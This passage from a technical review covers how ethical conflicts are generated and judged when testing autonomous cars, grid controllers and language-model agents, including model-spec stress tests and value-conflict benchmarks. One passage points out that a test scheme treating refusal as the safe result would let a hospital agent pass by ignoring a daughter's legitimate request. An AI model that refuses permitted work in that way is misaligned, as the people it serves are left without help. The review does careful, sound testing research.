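However, the four-hour budget was very small, allowing about 48 simulations at an average of five minutes each. With a population of six, MOSA would have completed roughly eight generations, and it had to evolve every change in a long sequence at once. More time might have helped it, although Ul Haq and colleagues consider much longer runs impractical.

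It is also unclear how much MORLOT could learn in 48 simulations. The weather, fog and light settings alone have over 100,000 combinations, so most table entries probably stayed empty. Ul Haq and colleagues credit the result to feedback after every change, which is plausible, but they didn't test a version without the learned tables.

To find dilemmas, a tester could give MORLOT one table for each pair of conflicting actions, using the joint objectives that MOSA also needs. The program would then steer toward whichever conflict was closest at the moment, though nobody appears to have tried this.

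### Cost, plausibility and variety

Choosing events during the run gets more information from each simulation than evolving whole scenarios, which gives one score at the end of each run. But it doesn't always need fewer simulations. The aircraft search used 2,000 runs for a single starting situation, which would take about a week at five minutes each, while *LawBreaker* used 420 for a whole search. Searching for a dilemma also requires simulating the car's alternatives.

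Plausibility depends more on the probability model than on reinforcement learning. MORLOT has no likelihood term. Ul Haq and colleagues use small steps and hand-written constraints to keep its events realistic, for instance to stop pedestrians from running into the car. But forty small steps in a row can turn clear air into the thickest fog, and MORLOT does not penalize that sequence for being unlikely. An evolutionary search could include a likelihood term too, if the tester had a model to calculate it from.

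Such a model can be hard to get. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States* (2023) warns that it may be infeasible to describe the probabilities of everyone's actions when those actions depend on each other. It suggests guiding the search with a classifier trained to recognize the moments people consider critical.

Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent over time, which can badly distort the estimated likelihood of human behaviour. Suppose one driver in ten fails to notice a siren. If the model samples this independently every second, ten seconds of not noticing has a probability of 1 in 10 billion. But a driver with loud music on may miss the siren the whole time, so the true probability could be close to 1 in 10. The tester can correct this by making the driver's inattention part of the simulation's state.

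Both methods are weak on variety. Adaptive stress testing concentrates on the most likely path, so most of its variety comes from new starting situations. The 28 near-collisions with ACAS X came from only 10 of the 2,700 starting situations. Ul Haq and colleagues mention an extension by Corso and others that adds domain knowledge to the reward and finds more diverse scenarios. MORLOT returns at most one test per requirement, or at most six here, so the variety of its tests depends on how finely the tester divides the targets.

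### Which faults to repair first

Developers need both the violation score, which measures how bad a choice was, and the likelihood of the path, which helps them judge how much that choice matters in traffic. Two near-collisions in the three-aircraft tests show why. In one, an aircraft had no room to escape because others were closing in from above and below. The path had a probability density of 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶, and Lee and colleagues doubted that there was any satisfactory way out. In the other, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and followed the same instruction to hold an identical climb rate. That path had a density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, nearly six billion times higher. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

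Repairs can also do harm. ACAS X could warn pilots earlier to guard against sudden aggressive manoeuvres, but it would then issue more unnecessary alerts on ordinary flights. A car that stops at the first sound of a siren might avoid some dilemmas but hold up traffic every day. Developers cannot weigh the benefit of a repair against its harm without knowing how likely the dilemma is.

The probability covers only what happens after a run starts. If every run begins on a narrow street with an ambulance 60 metres behind the car, the tester still has to multiply the probability by how often cars are in that position. Lee and colleagues found one near-collision whose starting position might not be reachable.

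The solution is also a single path, the most likely one that leads to a failure. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) describes it as the mode of the distribution of failures. A fault with one path of probability 0.01 would therefore rank above a fault with fifty paths of probability 0.001 each, although the second fault occurs five times as often. Developers should group paths by cause and estimate the total probability for each group before ranking the faults.

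Ranking by likelihood is also a problem for ethical testing because it puts faults that affect small groups last. If one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, a path that includes a wheelchair user loses 6.2 points of reward for that alone. The learner will usually find a more likely path without one, even if the car treats wheelchair users badly every time it meets them. To find such a fault, the tester can put a wheelchair user in the starting situation, so that paths are compared only by the likelihood of what happens next.

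## How stakeholders' judgments correct the model and steer the search

The violation score and the dilemma gap depend on values that a tester wrote down, such as −0.5 for damaging a parked car. Akintunde and colleagues would let stakeholders correct these values by disputing verdicts. SEED-SET, the method by Parashar and colleagues, learns the values from comparisons and uses them to choose the next test.

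### Two rounds of correction

Suppose a stakeholder reviews three tests of the car. The tolerance is 0.4, blocking the ambulance is worth −1, and harms add up.

| What the car did | Shortfall | Verdict | Stakeholder | Shortfall if damage is worth −0.45 | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged a car for no reason | 0.5 | fail | agrees | 0.45 | fail |
| Blocked the ambulance to spare one car | 0.5 | fail | agrees | 0.55 | fail |
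| Made way by damaging three cars | 0.5 | fail | disputes | 0.35 | pass |

She thinks the patient matters more than three dented cars, so the third test becomes a counterexample. If damaging one car is worth −*d*, the test passes only if 3*d* − 1 ≤ 0.4, so *d* can be at most about 0.467. The verdicts she accepted also require pointless damage to fail, so *d* has to stay above 0.4. The learning module could pick 0.45, and all three verdicts would then match hers.

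The King's paper doesn't specify how to choose among the values that fit, but it refers to existing work on learning from examples and on search-based repair of oracles. Changing the model as little as possible seems a sensible default, because one disputed verdict is weak evidence for a large revision.

In the second round, she sees a car that blocked the ambulance to spare two parked cars. Its shortfall is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so it passes, and she objects again. This test would fail only if *d* were below 0.3, but the verdict on pointless damage is right only if *d* is above 0.4, so the learning module has to change something besides *d*. If it lowers the tolerance to 0.3 and sets *d* to 0.32, all four verdicts match her judgment. They also match if it keeps the tolerance at 0.4, lowers the value of blocking the ambulance to −1.5, and sets *d* to 0.5.

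The loop now stops because she accepts every verdict, although the car still fails three of the four tests. One failure disappeared without any change to the car, when the damage to three cars became acceptable. A manufacturer running the loop alone could dispute every failure until its car passed, so a pass means little unless the report names the group whose model produced it.

### Stakeholders who change their answers

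The stopping rule works best if people judge the same test the same way twice, but they often don't. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The analysis covers 404 participants who completed at least three sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time. They were less consistent on pairs with more trade-offs.

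If a stakeholder reverses her usual judgment 6% of the time, a batch of 20 tests has a 71% chance of containing at least one reversal. If she does so 20% of the time, the chance is almost 99%. The loop could keep refitting the model to accidental objections, or stop because she happened to accept a verdict she would usually reject. Dilemmas make this worse, because people waver most on the scenarios that reveal most about the model.

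A tester can show disputed tests again a few days later and refit the model only to objections that recur. But a stakeholder may change her answer because thinking about 20 ambulance conflicts has improved her judgment, and the model should then follow the later answer. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer factors over time, while others seemed to fluctuate at random. They warn that choices alone reveal little about why a person changed, so the tester would have to ask.

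### How SEED-SET chooses its next test

SEED-SET replaces the pass-or-fail judgment with a simpler one about which of two outcomes is better. Nobody has to set a tolerance or assign a number to damage such as a dented car.

In its main example, a scenario describes a power grid. The larger grid has 30 *buses*, which are junctions where lines, generators or customers connect, and each of its scenarios has 40 numbers. Half of them indicate whether a site has a local energy source, such as a solar inverter or a battery, and the other half are limits on the reactive power (which supports the voltage) that each site can supply. The simulator uses these numbers to calculate four outcomes: how even the voltage is, the total cost, how well the grid serves priority areas such as rural ones, and how well it withstands faults.

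SEED-SET learns two models, both of them *Gaussian processes*. A Gaussian process gives a prediction along with its uncertainty, which is small near the data collected so far and large far from it. The outcome model, *g*, predicts the four outcomes from the 40 numbers. The preference model, *h*, turns the outcomes into a single score for how much the stakeholder likes them. (Exact Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate, so Parashar and colleagues use an approximation.)

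Nobody observes the preference score directly. SEED-SET infers it from comparisons, assuming that a stakeholder prefers outcome $y_1$ to outcome $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{h(y_1)-h(y_2)}{\sqrt{2}\,\lambda}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and λ measures how noisy the answers are. Two outcomes with equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of √2λ gives 84%, and twice that gap gives 98%. An occasional odd answer therefore doesn't overturn the model.

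The program then repeats four steps:

1. Choose the two scenarios that promise most under the selection rule below.
2. Simulate both and record their outcomes.
3. Ask the evaluator which outcome is better.
4. Update both models.

The selection rule is

$$V(x) = I(g_x; y \mid D) + \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\, I(h_y; z \mid D) + \mathbb{E}[h_y] \,\big]$$

where *D* is the data so far, *z* is the stakeholder's judgment, and 𝔼 stands for an average over what the models consider likely. *I* is *mutual information*, the amount by which an observation should reduce uncertainty.

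The first term is large for scenarios whose outcomes the program can't yet predict. A web explainer for the method, *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, writes it as

$$I(x;y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \log\left(1+\frac{\sigma_j(x)^2}{\eta^2}\right)$$

with $\sigma_j$ for the uncertainty about outcome *j* and η for the measurement noise. An outcome whose uncertainty equals the noise adds 0.35, and one with three times as much adds 1.15.

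The second term is large where the program can't yet predict how the stakeholder would judge the outcome. In the ambulance case, this term might favour streets where the choice is between two scraped cars and a ten-second delay. The third term is the expected preference score, which pulls the search towards outcomes the stakeholder probably likes. The rule adds the terms without weights, so the balance between learning the stakeholder's judgments and pursuing outcomes they like depends on the scale of the preference score.

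The simulator determines the outcomes of each arrangement of 40 numbers, so the preference model only has to learn how a stakeholder ranks four outcomes. This takes far fewer comparisons than learning how she ranks the arrangements themselves.

### Results on grids, fires and routes

Parashar and colleagues tried SEED-SET on three applications, using GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, as the stakeholder. A prompt specified which outcomes it should prefer. To measure success, they wrote by hand, for each task, a formula meant to express the same preference.

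| Task | Numbers per scenario | Outcomes to prefer | Formula for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid, 5 buses | 10 | high priority coverage, then low cost | priority − 0.5 × cost |
| Power grid, 30 buses | 40 | high priority coverage, then low cost | priority − 0.5 × cost |
| Fire rescue by drone | 30 | high chemical damage and high risk of spread | chemical damage + spread |
| Traffic routing | 4 | long routes close to pedestrians and schools | closeness + length |

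The main baselines were random sampling, a single Gaussian process that maps scenarios directly to preferences, and two methods that learn a boundary between preferred and rejected scenarios. Each experiment had five runs with different random seeds.

SEED-SET had the highest average score on every task. The single Gaussian process beat random sampling on the small grid but failed on the large one, which is consistent with the argument for splitting the problem. On the routing task, it got stuck at a mediocre solution. The two boundary methods failed on both grids, though Parashar and colleagues note that these methods are designed to predict answers rather than generate preferred scenarios.

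The main results are up to 2 times as many optimal test cases and 1.25 times the coverage. According to the explainer, "optimal" means in the top tenth by the hand-written score. MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems* reports more than twice as many optimal test cases, which is more than the paper claims. Five runs can reveal a large gap between methods but are too few to measure its size precisely.

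SEED-SET would also be expected to beat random sampling on this measure, because it is designed to seek a high preference score and random sampling isn't. BOPE, an earlier method that learns preferences and chooses experiments in separate stages, is a stronger baseline. SEED-SET beat all four BOPE variants, but only on the small grid, and the closest variant's score followed a similar path before levelling off at a lower value.

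In the fire task, the researchers also tested the selection rule with parts removed. The preference term alone did better than the two information terms alone, and the full rule did only slightly better than the preference term. Much of the gain in score therefore came from pursuing preferred outcomes.

The coverage figure is harder to interpret. It adds up how widely the scenarios' numbers vary, but only 9 of the 30 numbers in the fire task affect the scenario. If the figure includes the other 21, a search can raise its coverage by varying numbers that have no effect. Even if it excludes them, it measures the variety of inputs, not of ethical conflicts.

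### Preferred outcomes are not faults

The search favours scenarios that match a stated preference. In the grid task, that preference was for good outcomes, so a high score means that the energy sources serve priority areas at low cost. This makes the task closer to designing a good grid than to finding faults in a controller. MIT News gives the example of a grid that favours richer districts at peak times and leaves poorer ones prone to outages, but the preference term in this experiment steered the search away from such outcomes.

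In the fire and routing tasks, the search looks for bad outcomes. For the fire task, SEED-SET prompted GPT-4o to prefer harder scenarios, defined as those with more damage. But if burning buildings stand close together, all of the drone's options may be bad, and SEED-SET doesn't compare the drone's decision with the alternatives.

A tester could add that comparison by using the learned preference score *h* in the deontological or consequentialist oracle. The simulator would run the car's own choice and an alternative in the same scenario, producing outcomes *y* and *y′* respectively, and the violation score would be *h*(*y′*) − *h*(*y*) − ε. The value of each outcome would then come from stakeholders' comparisons instead of a tester's guess. No published experiment appears to have tried this, and ε would need a new scale because the preference score has no natural unit.

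The list of outcomes also has to be complete before testing starts, an assumption Parashar and colleagues state. If the list for the ambulance test includes delay and damage to cars but not how closely the car passes cyclists, a stakeholder who cares about cyclists will rank two outcomes differently even though their numbers are identical, and the preference model will treat her answers as noise. The King's group planned to have stakeholders watch the whole run, which would at least let her see the cyclist.

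### GPT-4o in place of people

Parashar, quoted in MIT News, says the method uses a language model because people who judge hundreds or thousands of scenarios get tired and become inconsistent. But the method works with any evaluator, including a person. The researchers still need a user study to find out whether the scenarios help with real decisions.

In the grid task, GPT-4o had very little to judge. The prompt told it to choose the outcome with the higher priority value, unless the two were within 0.5 of each other, in which case it should choose the cheaper one. A single line of code could do the same. The rule can also go round in a circle:

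| Outcome | Priority | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3 |
| B | 0.6 | 2 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 |

B beats A on cost, C beats B on cost, and A beats C on priority. No preference score can represent this cycle, and neither can the hand-written formula, which ranks C first. These values are invented, so the cycle may never have occurred in the experiment, but an evaluator that followed the prompt perfectly could still disagree with both the preference model and the formula.

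The researchers checked whether their formula matched GPT-4o's choices by having GPT-4o judge a tournament between sampled outcomes. The resulting rankings showed roughly the same trends as the formula on both grids. On the fire task, the researchers also varied the evaluator's temperature (which controls how random its answers are), its prompt, and the model used. The average score was 5.23 in the standard setup, 5.40 across five temperatures, 5.26 across three prompts, and 5.37 across three OpenAI models, with standard deviations between 0.56 and 0.58.

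This is a good reply to the worry that the results depend on one model or one wording. It doesn't show that the stand-in judges as people would, because every check compares a language model with another language model or with a formula the researchers wrote.

Comparisons with people are less reassuring. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and other models the same kidney choices as human participants. The models mostly agreed with people when one patient was better on every count, but often sided against the human majority when the choice was contested. The models' answers were also far more uniform. People departed from their group's most common answer 17.31% of the time, while GPT-4o departed from its own 2.98% of the time. When offered a coin flip, people used it much more often than the models did.

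Other studies point the same way:

- *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models matched human ratings on familiar moral scenarios but missed small changes in wording that reversed the meaning. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than wrongfully convicted ones. The models rated the two about equally.
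- *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger and more capable models deviated more from a sample of US adults, so newer models won't necessarily make better stand-ins.
- Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared reasons as well as verdicts on 500 moral questions. Models often gave the same verdict as the human majority but put different weight on considerations such as harm, promises and desert.

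Most of this evidence is about a model's own moral choices, whereas SEED-SET gives the model a criterion for what to prefer. The risk is small if that criterion is as exact as the one for the grid, but it grows as the criterion gets vaguer, because the model then has to rely on its own priorities. However, the language model is only needed when the criterion is vague, since a formula could otherwise replace it.

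Parashar and colleagues used human data once, from a set of people's choices about how to travel between Sydney and Melbourne. They showed the language model the details of 12 travellers and asked which of two profiles was more likely to fly. In the scenarios the model picked, the average travel time was close to that of real air travellers (115 against 125), but the average waiting time was nearly twice as long (87 against 47), a difference they attributed to their simulator. The task was to predict a choice of transport, so it provides little evidence about ethical judgment.

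Replacing the stand-in with people could also shrink the gains. SEED-SET assumes that a stakeholder's underlying preference stays fixed. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulated people whose preferences changed, and tested whether carefully chosen questions still helped a program learn more than random ones did. The chosen questions helped more when preferences were slightly unstable, but could be less efficient than random ones when preferences were very unstable. They also lost their advantage when the program assumed a badly wrong kind of preference model.

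A compromise is to let the language model answer the easy comparisons and pass the close ones to a stakeholder. SEED-SET's use of stand-ins builds on *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025), a paper about auctions in which the language model keeps a record of its conversation with the person it represents and can ask her more questions. If stakeholders' own answers are available, a language model may not be needed. Dickerson and colleagues trained four models on 3,960 human choices, and the best predicted 77% of new choices, about as many as a simple decision tree trained on the same data.

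### One averaged model or several

Stakeholders also disagree with each other, and retesting doesn't remove that disagreement. Parashar and colleagues ran SEED-SET for two simulated stakeholders, one concerned mainly with covering priority areas and the other with keeping cost low. The best scenario for the first had high priority coverage and high cost, while the best for the second had low coverage and low cost. The search clearly follows the preference it is given. Both stakeholders were prompts with opposite instructions, so the experiment can't show how much real groups would differ.

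In another test, GPT-4o had to find a fair compromise between four stakeholders described in a single prompt. The policymaker and the community advocate both wanted fairness and priority coverage, the market operator wanted low cost, and the utility operator wanted resilience and low cost. When the researchers removed low cost from the utility operator's wishes, the search moved to scenarios with higher costs and better coverage. The compromise thus depended on how many stakeholders mentioned cost. Adding a second market operator might change the result even if nobody's values changed, and there is no stated rule for judging whether that would be fair.

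Pooling everyone's comparisons into one preference model also implicitly applies a voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that the most common way of fitting a single score to conflicting comparisons ranks options by *Borda count*, the share of comparisons an option wins against the alternatives. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this favours options that few people strongly object to. The theorem doesn't strictly cover SEED-SET, which uses a slightly different probability curve, but SEED-SET would also have to reduce a divided group's judgments to one score.

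Suppose 100 stakeholders rank three ways for the car to respond to the ambulance. Sixty rank scraping a parked car first, mounting the kerb second and waiting third. The other forty rank mounting the kerb first, waiting second and scraping a parked car third.

| Option | Comparisons won, all three options | Comparisons won without waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Scrape a parked car | 60% | 60% |
| Mount the kerb | 70% | 40% |
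| Wait | 20% | |

The averaged model rates the kerb highest, although 60 of the 100 stakeholders would rather scrape a parked car. If the tests never include waiting, the model rates scraping highest instead, even though nobody has changed their mind about the kerb or the parked car. This matters more in search-based testing than in an ordinary survey, because the search chooses which comparisons people see. A search that keeps returning streets where the car waits would push the averaged model towards the kerb, and that model would then steer the search.

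An averaged model also can't distinguish a divided group from an undecided one. If 60% of answers favour the scrape and 40% the kerb, the preference model infers a small gap between the two options, whether 60 people are certain one way and 40 the other, or all 100 are nearly indifferent. Indifference suggests a wider tolerance, whereas a firm split needs negotiation.

Akintunde and colleagues chose separate models, which keep the split visible. This requires more comparisons, because each group has to supply its own, and a small group may struggle to supply enough. But a group's size no longer decides how much its judgment counts. If wheelchair users made up one in 500 of the people surveyed, they would barely affect an average, but with their own model they could fail a car that everyone else passes.

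With separate models, the search could also look for scenarios in which two groups' verdicts differ, for the groups to discuss in the negotiation. For example, a car that damages three parked cars to make way fails under the original ambulance model but passes under the stakeholder's corrected model. This would take little extra computation, since both models can score the same simulated runs, but no published test of the idea has turned up.

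## How ethical conflicts are generated for language-model agents

A language-model agent reads text and acts through *tools*, which are functions it can call to search a database, send an email or cancel a booking. Suppose such an agent arranges patient transport for a hospital, and a woman writes to ask where her father is. The booking system records his location, along with a note from him asking staff not to tell his relatives. The agent has to weigh the daughter's worry against the father's privacy.

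A simulator can produce an ambulance conflict by changing speeds and distances, but somebody has to write this one, and the writer is usually another language model. The same parts of the method are still there in a different form:

| | Car in a simulator | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | positions, speeds and timings | a message or task, stored records, a set of tools |
| Action | steering and braking | a reply, a tool call, or a sequence of both |
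| Oracle | values of simulated outcomes | a check of the final records, a fixed formula, or a model that reads the transcript |
| Coverage | sets of competing actions | pairs of values, or cells in a grid of topics |

A language-model agent's possible actions are much harder to list than a car's. The transport agent could give the address, refuse, pass the message to a nurse, or ask the father for permission. Asking the father may satisfy both duties, in which case the scenario isn't the dilemma its writer intended. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) limits the options by having its generator write the available actions along with the starting situation. This makes the agent's choice easier to judge, but the agent can't choose a solution that the generator left out.

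Written scenarios also tend to make the ethical conflict obvious. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Sixty-six used fixed sets of cases, and almost all picked out the morally relevant facts in advance. An agent that sensibly answers a question about privacy versus compassion may still overlook a note in a booking system that raises the same conflict.

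### Conflicts from pairs of values

Many generators start with two values and ask a language model to write a situation in which they conflict. The largest example, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that earlier research had found in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's language model. In one generated situation, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. The model has to choose between following the instruction and serving the company's interests.

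*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its value pairs from a psychological theory. Shalom Schwartz arranged ten basic values in a circle, with opposed values on opposite sides. The study uses 12 opposed pairs, such as power and concern for all people, with a public, a professional and a personal scenario for each. GPT-4o wrote 1,440 questions from these 36 templates. The ten models tested ranked tradition and kindness to people one is close to higher relative to other values in these conflicts than in an abstract questionnaire, so a questionnaire is a poor substitute for testing models on conflicts.

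Both studies posed questions to a chatbot. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng et al., 2026) instead built tasks for agents with tools. It took 332 values from 28 psychological inventories, listed every pair within each inventory, removed pairs that overlapped in meaning, and drew one pair for each task. This produced 4,335 tasks in 394 small software environments. Psychologists checked every task, and one criterion was that the conflict must emerge from the agent's work rather than appear in the instructions.

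| Study | Possible pairs | How the researchers chose | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stress-Testing Model Specs* | about 5.5 million | 150,000 at random | over 410,000 |
| *Probing the Structure and Dynamics* | 45 | 12 by theory | 1,440 |
| *Agent-ValueBench* | at least 1,804 within inventories, before filtering | one random draw per task | 4,335 |

Pairing values resembles pairwise coverage of competing actions, but it guarantees less coverage. The random sample in *Stress-Testing Model Specs* included under 3% of the possible pairs. A covering array can't help much, because each scenario is written for a single pair. Covering every pair would also produce redundant scenarios, since many of the thousands of values are near-synonyms.

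A scenario may cover a pair of values without forcing a choice between them. "Privacy against family loyalty" describes what is at stake for the hospital agent but not what it can do, and it could respect both values by asking the father first. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) has a language model write the facts and the two duties as logical formulas for Z3, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. This could catch a false dilemma, but only if the formulas accurately represent the story. The prompt recommends writing the duties as direct opposites where the values conflict, and a model that misapplies this advice could make almost any two duties conflict.

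### Keeping written scenarios varied

Asking a model for many scenarios tends to produce the same few stories. *The Shadow Self* (2026), which tests agents in written situations, reports that directly prompted scenarios followed a few patterns even when the researchers raised the randomness of the output.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues dealt with this in three ways. They split the writing among three models that tend to write differently. They added two versions of each question, each from a user who strongly favours one of the values. They then converted every question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and repeatedly picked the question farthest from those already picked. They stopped when the next question was within a distance of 0.4 of one already picked, which left about 300,000 questions.

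Even at that distance, two questions can pose the same conflict. In one published pair, both users have a chance to lead a start-up that would require 70 to 80 hours a week, and both fear missing their children's early years. Only details such as the industry and the children's ages differ. As with driving scenarios, measuring the distance between inputs can't replace counting distinct conflicts.

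### Disagreement as a sign of an unclear rule

The stress test was meant to find problems in *model specifications*, the documents in which companies describe how their models should behave. A specification serves as the ethical model here, so the aim is similar to that of the dilemma search. But a specification does not assign numerical values to actions, so a tester cannot calculate the gap between the two best options.

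The researchers used disagreement between models instead. For each value in a pair, a model wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), then placed the answers of 12 models on it. The score for a question *x* is

$$D(x) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} SD(r_1^v, \dots, r_{12}^v)$$

where $r_i^v$ is model *i*'s position on value *v* and *SD* is the standard deviation. If six models score 1 and six score 4, *D* is 1.5, the threshold for high disagreement. More than 70,000 questions showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

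The team then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. If five different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. All five models broke the specification on 1.1% of randomly chosen questions and 5.1% of questions where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. One cause was a clash between the instruction to assume good intentions and the restrictions on risky information.

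Disagreement between models therefore helps locate unclear rules, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that all the models share or show which models are right. If 11 models protect the father's privacy and one gives out his address, the problem is more likely in that model than in the specification.

*Agent-ValueBench* measures which of two values an agent favours. Each task comes with two example solutions, one for each value, and a list of observable steps. A model judge gives each step 0, 1 or 2 points, and the weighted total becomes a score that appears to run from 0 to 10. In an inventory of everyday values, loyalty to family averaged 7.54 and privacy 3.59 across 14 models. These scores describe what the agents favoured but do not show a fault, because the benchmark does not specify which value should take priority.

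The scores also changed with the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools. In 74% of 93 comparisons, the same model's score for a value varied by more than one point across four harnesses. Each value appears in only about 26 tasks on average, so some of the smaller shifts may be noise, but noise is less likely to explain why one of GPT-5.4's scores rose from 4.08 to 8.48. Tests should therefore treat the model and its harness as one system and be repeated when the harness changes.

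### Models as judges

The compliance results depend on three language-model judges, which each read the specification, the question and the answer. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed about 72% of the time on average.

Much of the judges' 72% agreement could be due to chance. Two judges who each flagged 40% of answers at random would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. The judges therefore achieved (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42 of the possible improvement over chance, a measure known as *kappa*. The researchers found that most disagreements came from different readings of the rules. For example, when a home-school science curriculum left out evolution, one judge accepted it because it contained nothing false, while another considered the omission inaccurate.

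The failure rate also depends heavily on how the judges' verdicts are combined. Among the questions with the highest disagreement, all five OpenAI models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough to count as a failure.

Language models are better judges when they only have to rate how strongly an answer expresses a value. In the study based on Schwartz's theory, GPT-4o's ratings agreed with those of three human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. However, the annotators were data science undergraduates, and recognising a value is easier than deciding whether an action was right. When a model has to make that decision, its own priorities may affect the result. The language models that Parashar and colleagues use in place of stakeholders have the same weakness.

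### Tests from ethical principles

*Ethics Testing* (Tan, Wang and Li, 2026) starts from single principles instead of conflicts, and defines ethics testing for systems that generate content. The tester takes a harmless request, applies a rule that adds something unethical, and checks whether the system produces the unethical content or refuses. The assumption that unethical inputs derive from ethical ones draws on Mencius and Aristotle, who held that people start out good.

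Coverage comes from a list of 17 principles, including privacy, fairness and avoiding harm. Each principle supplies criteria to cover, such as the types of harm in a published taxonomy. The paper describes four obstacles:

- Ethics testing spans several disciplines that understand ethics differently.
- Standard measures of software quality leave ethics out.
- Testers have no systematic strategy for problems with many forms.
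- They have no oracle for output that mixes new content with explanations and warnings.

Unlike a search for ethical faults, this definition treats refusal as the safe result. The hospital agent could pass by ignoring the daughter's message, even though it could have asked her father or a nurse. Tests that cover each principle separately also do not deliberately create conflicts between principles, and 17 principles form 136 pairs.

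Vasconcelos and Canedo presented *A Fuzzing-Based Framework for Automated Ethical Risk Detection in Large Language Models* at a 2026 workshop on requirements engineering. *Fuzzing* means sending a system many automatically varied inputs. They turned six risks to fairness, accountability and transparency into tests, and replaced model judges with formulas whose thresholds they fixed in advance. They ran 8,880 test cases on commercial models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

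| What the test varies or asks | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| A protected attribute, such as gender or age | 79.17% |
| An irrelevant detail, such as a hobby or pet | 70.00% |
| The user's social or educational background | 55.44% |
| A user contests a decision or applies pressure | 30.79% |
| Two equivalent cases, or a request for an explanation | 12.75% |
| The same question in regional or cultural terms | 12.28% |

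The overall failure rate was 32.69%, but 3,600 of the cases came from the test with the lowest rate. If all six tests counted equally, the rate would be about 43%.

The top figure is weak evidence of discrimination. Two answers fail if their measured similarity in meaning is below 0.80, and the median similarity in that test was 0.804. Nearly half of the pairs could therefore fail on this condition alone, even if both answers gave the same advice in different words. Changing a hobby or a pet caused almost as many failures, under slightly looser thresholds, which also suggests that much of the result is ordinary variation in wording. A tester could check this by sending the same prompt twice and counting how often the answers fail.

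### How an average hides a defect

A generated test suite can contain the scenario needed to expose a fault and still appear to show that nothing is wrong. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) put seven defects into an airline's customer-service agent. None was an ethical defect, but the study's arithmetic also applies to ethical tests.

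Let $x_i$ be 1 if the agent passes scenario *i* without the defect and 0 if it fails, and let $x_i'$ be the same with the defect. The change in the average pass rate over *N* scenarios is

$$p - p' = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - x_i') \le \frac{b}{N}$$

where *b* is the number of scenarios that the defect touches and that the agent passed before. A scenario the defect doesn't reach contributes nothing, and one that the agent already failed can't lower the rate further.

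Yadav's generated suite had 90 scenarios. A defect counted as detected if the pass rate fell by more than 10 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. Removing the agent's tool for cancelling bookings affected 12 scenarios, eight of which the agent had passed. This defect could therefore lower the pass rate by at most 8/90, or about 9 points, so it went undetected even though the agent then failed all eight.

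| Defect | Scenarios touched | Largest possible drop | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation tool removed | 12 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 24-hour cancellation rule deleted | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Agent always transfers to a human | 9 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Only the first 40% of the policy kept | 51 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

Only the transfer defect met both conditions. Its measured drop exceeds the limit because Yadav counted only scenarios that mention transfers, while the defect also changed the agent's behaviour in other scenarios. A suite of 50 handwritten tasks detected none of the seven defects. The agent without the cancellation tool passed 27 of these tasks, up from 25 before the tool was removed, because random changes in its other results outweighed the three tasks it lost.

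Making the test suites more diverse helped little. The generator had extracted 30 requirements from the airline's policy and written a normal, an unusual and a difficult scenario for each, but the deleted 24-hour rule was not among the requirements. Adding simulated customer types gave no steady improvement, though it also made the suites larger, so its effect is hard to isolate. Mixing the three kinds of scenario helped somewhat. Suites of 30 normal scenarios never detected a defect, while mixed suites of the same size did so in 6 of 140 trials, five of them for the transfer defect.

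Yadav recommends scoring each part of a suite separately, and this matters even more for an ethical suite. Suppose a suite has one scenario for each of 13 pairs of actions, and a defect swaps two neighbouring priorities. This changes the result for only one pair, so the average falls by at most 1/13, or 7.7 percentage points. The tester should report a result for every pair and run each scenario several times, because single results are unreliable. When Yadav repeated the handwritten cancellation tasks, two of the three original passes did not recur.

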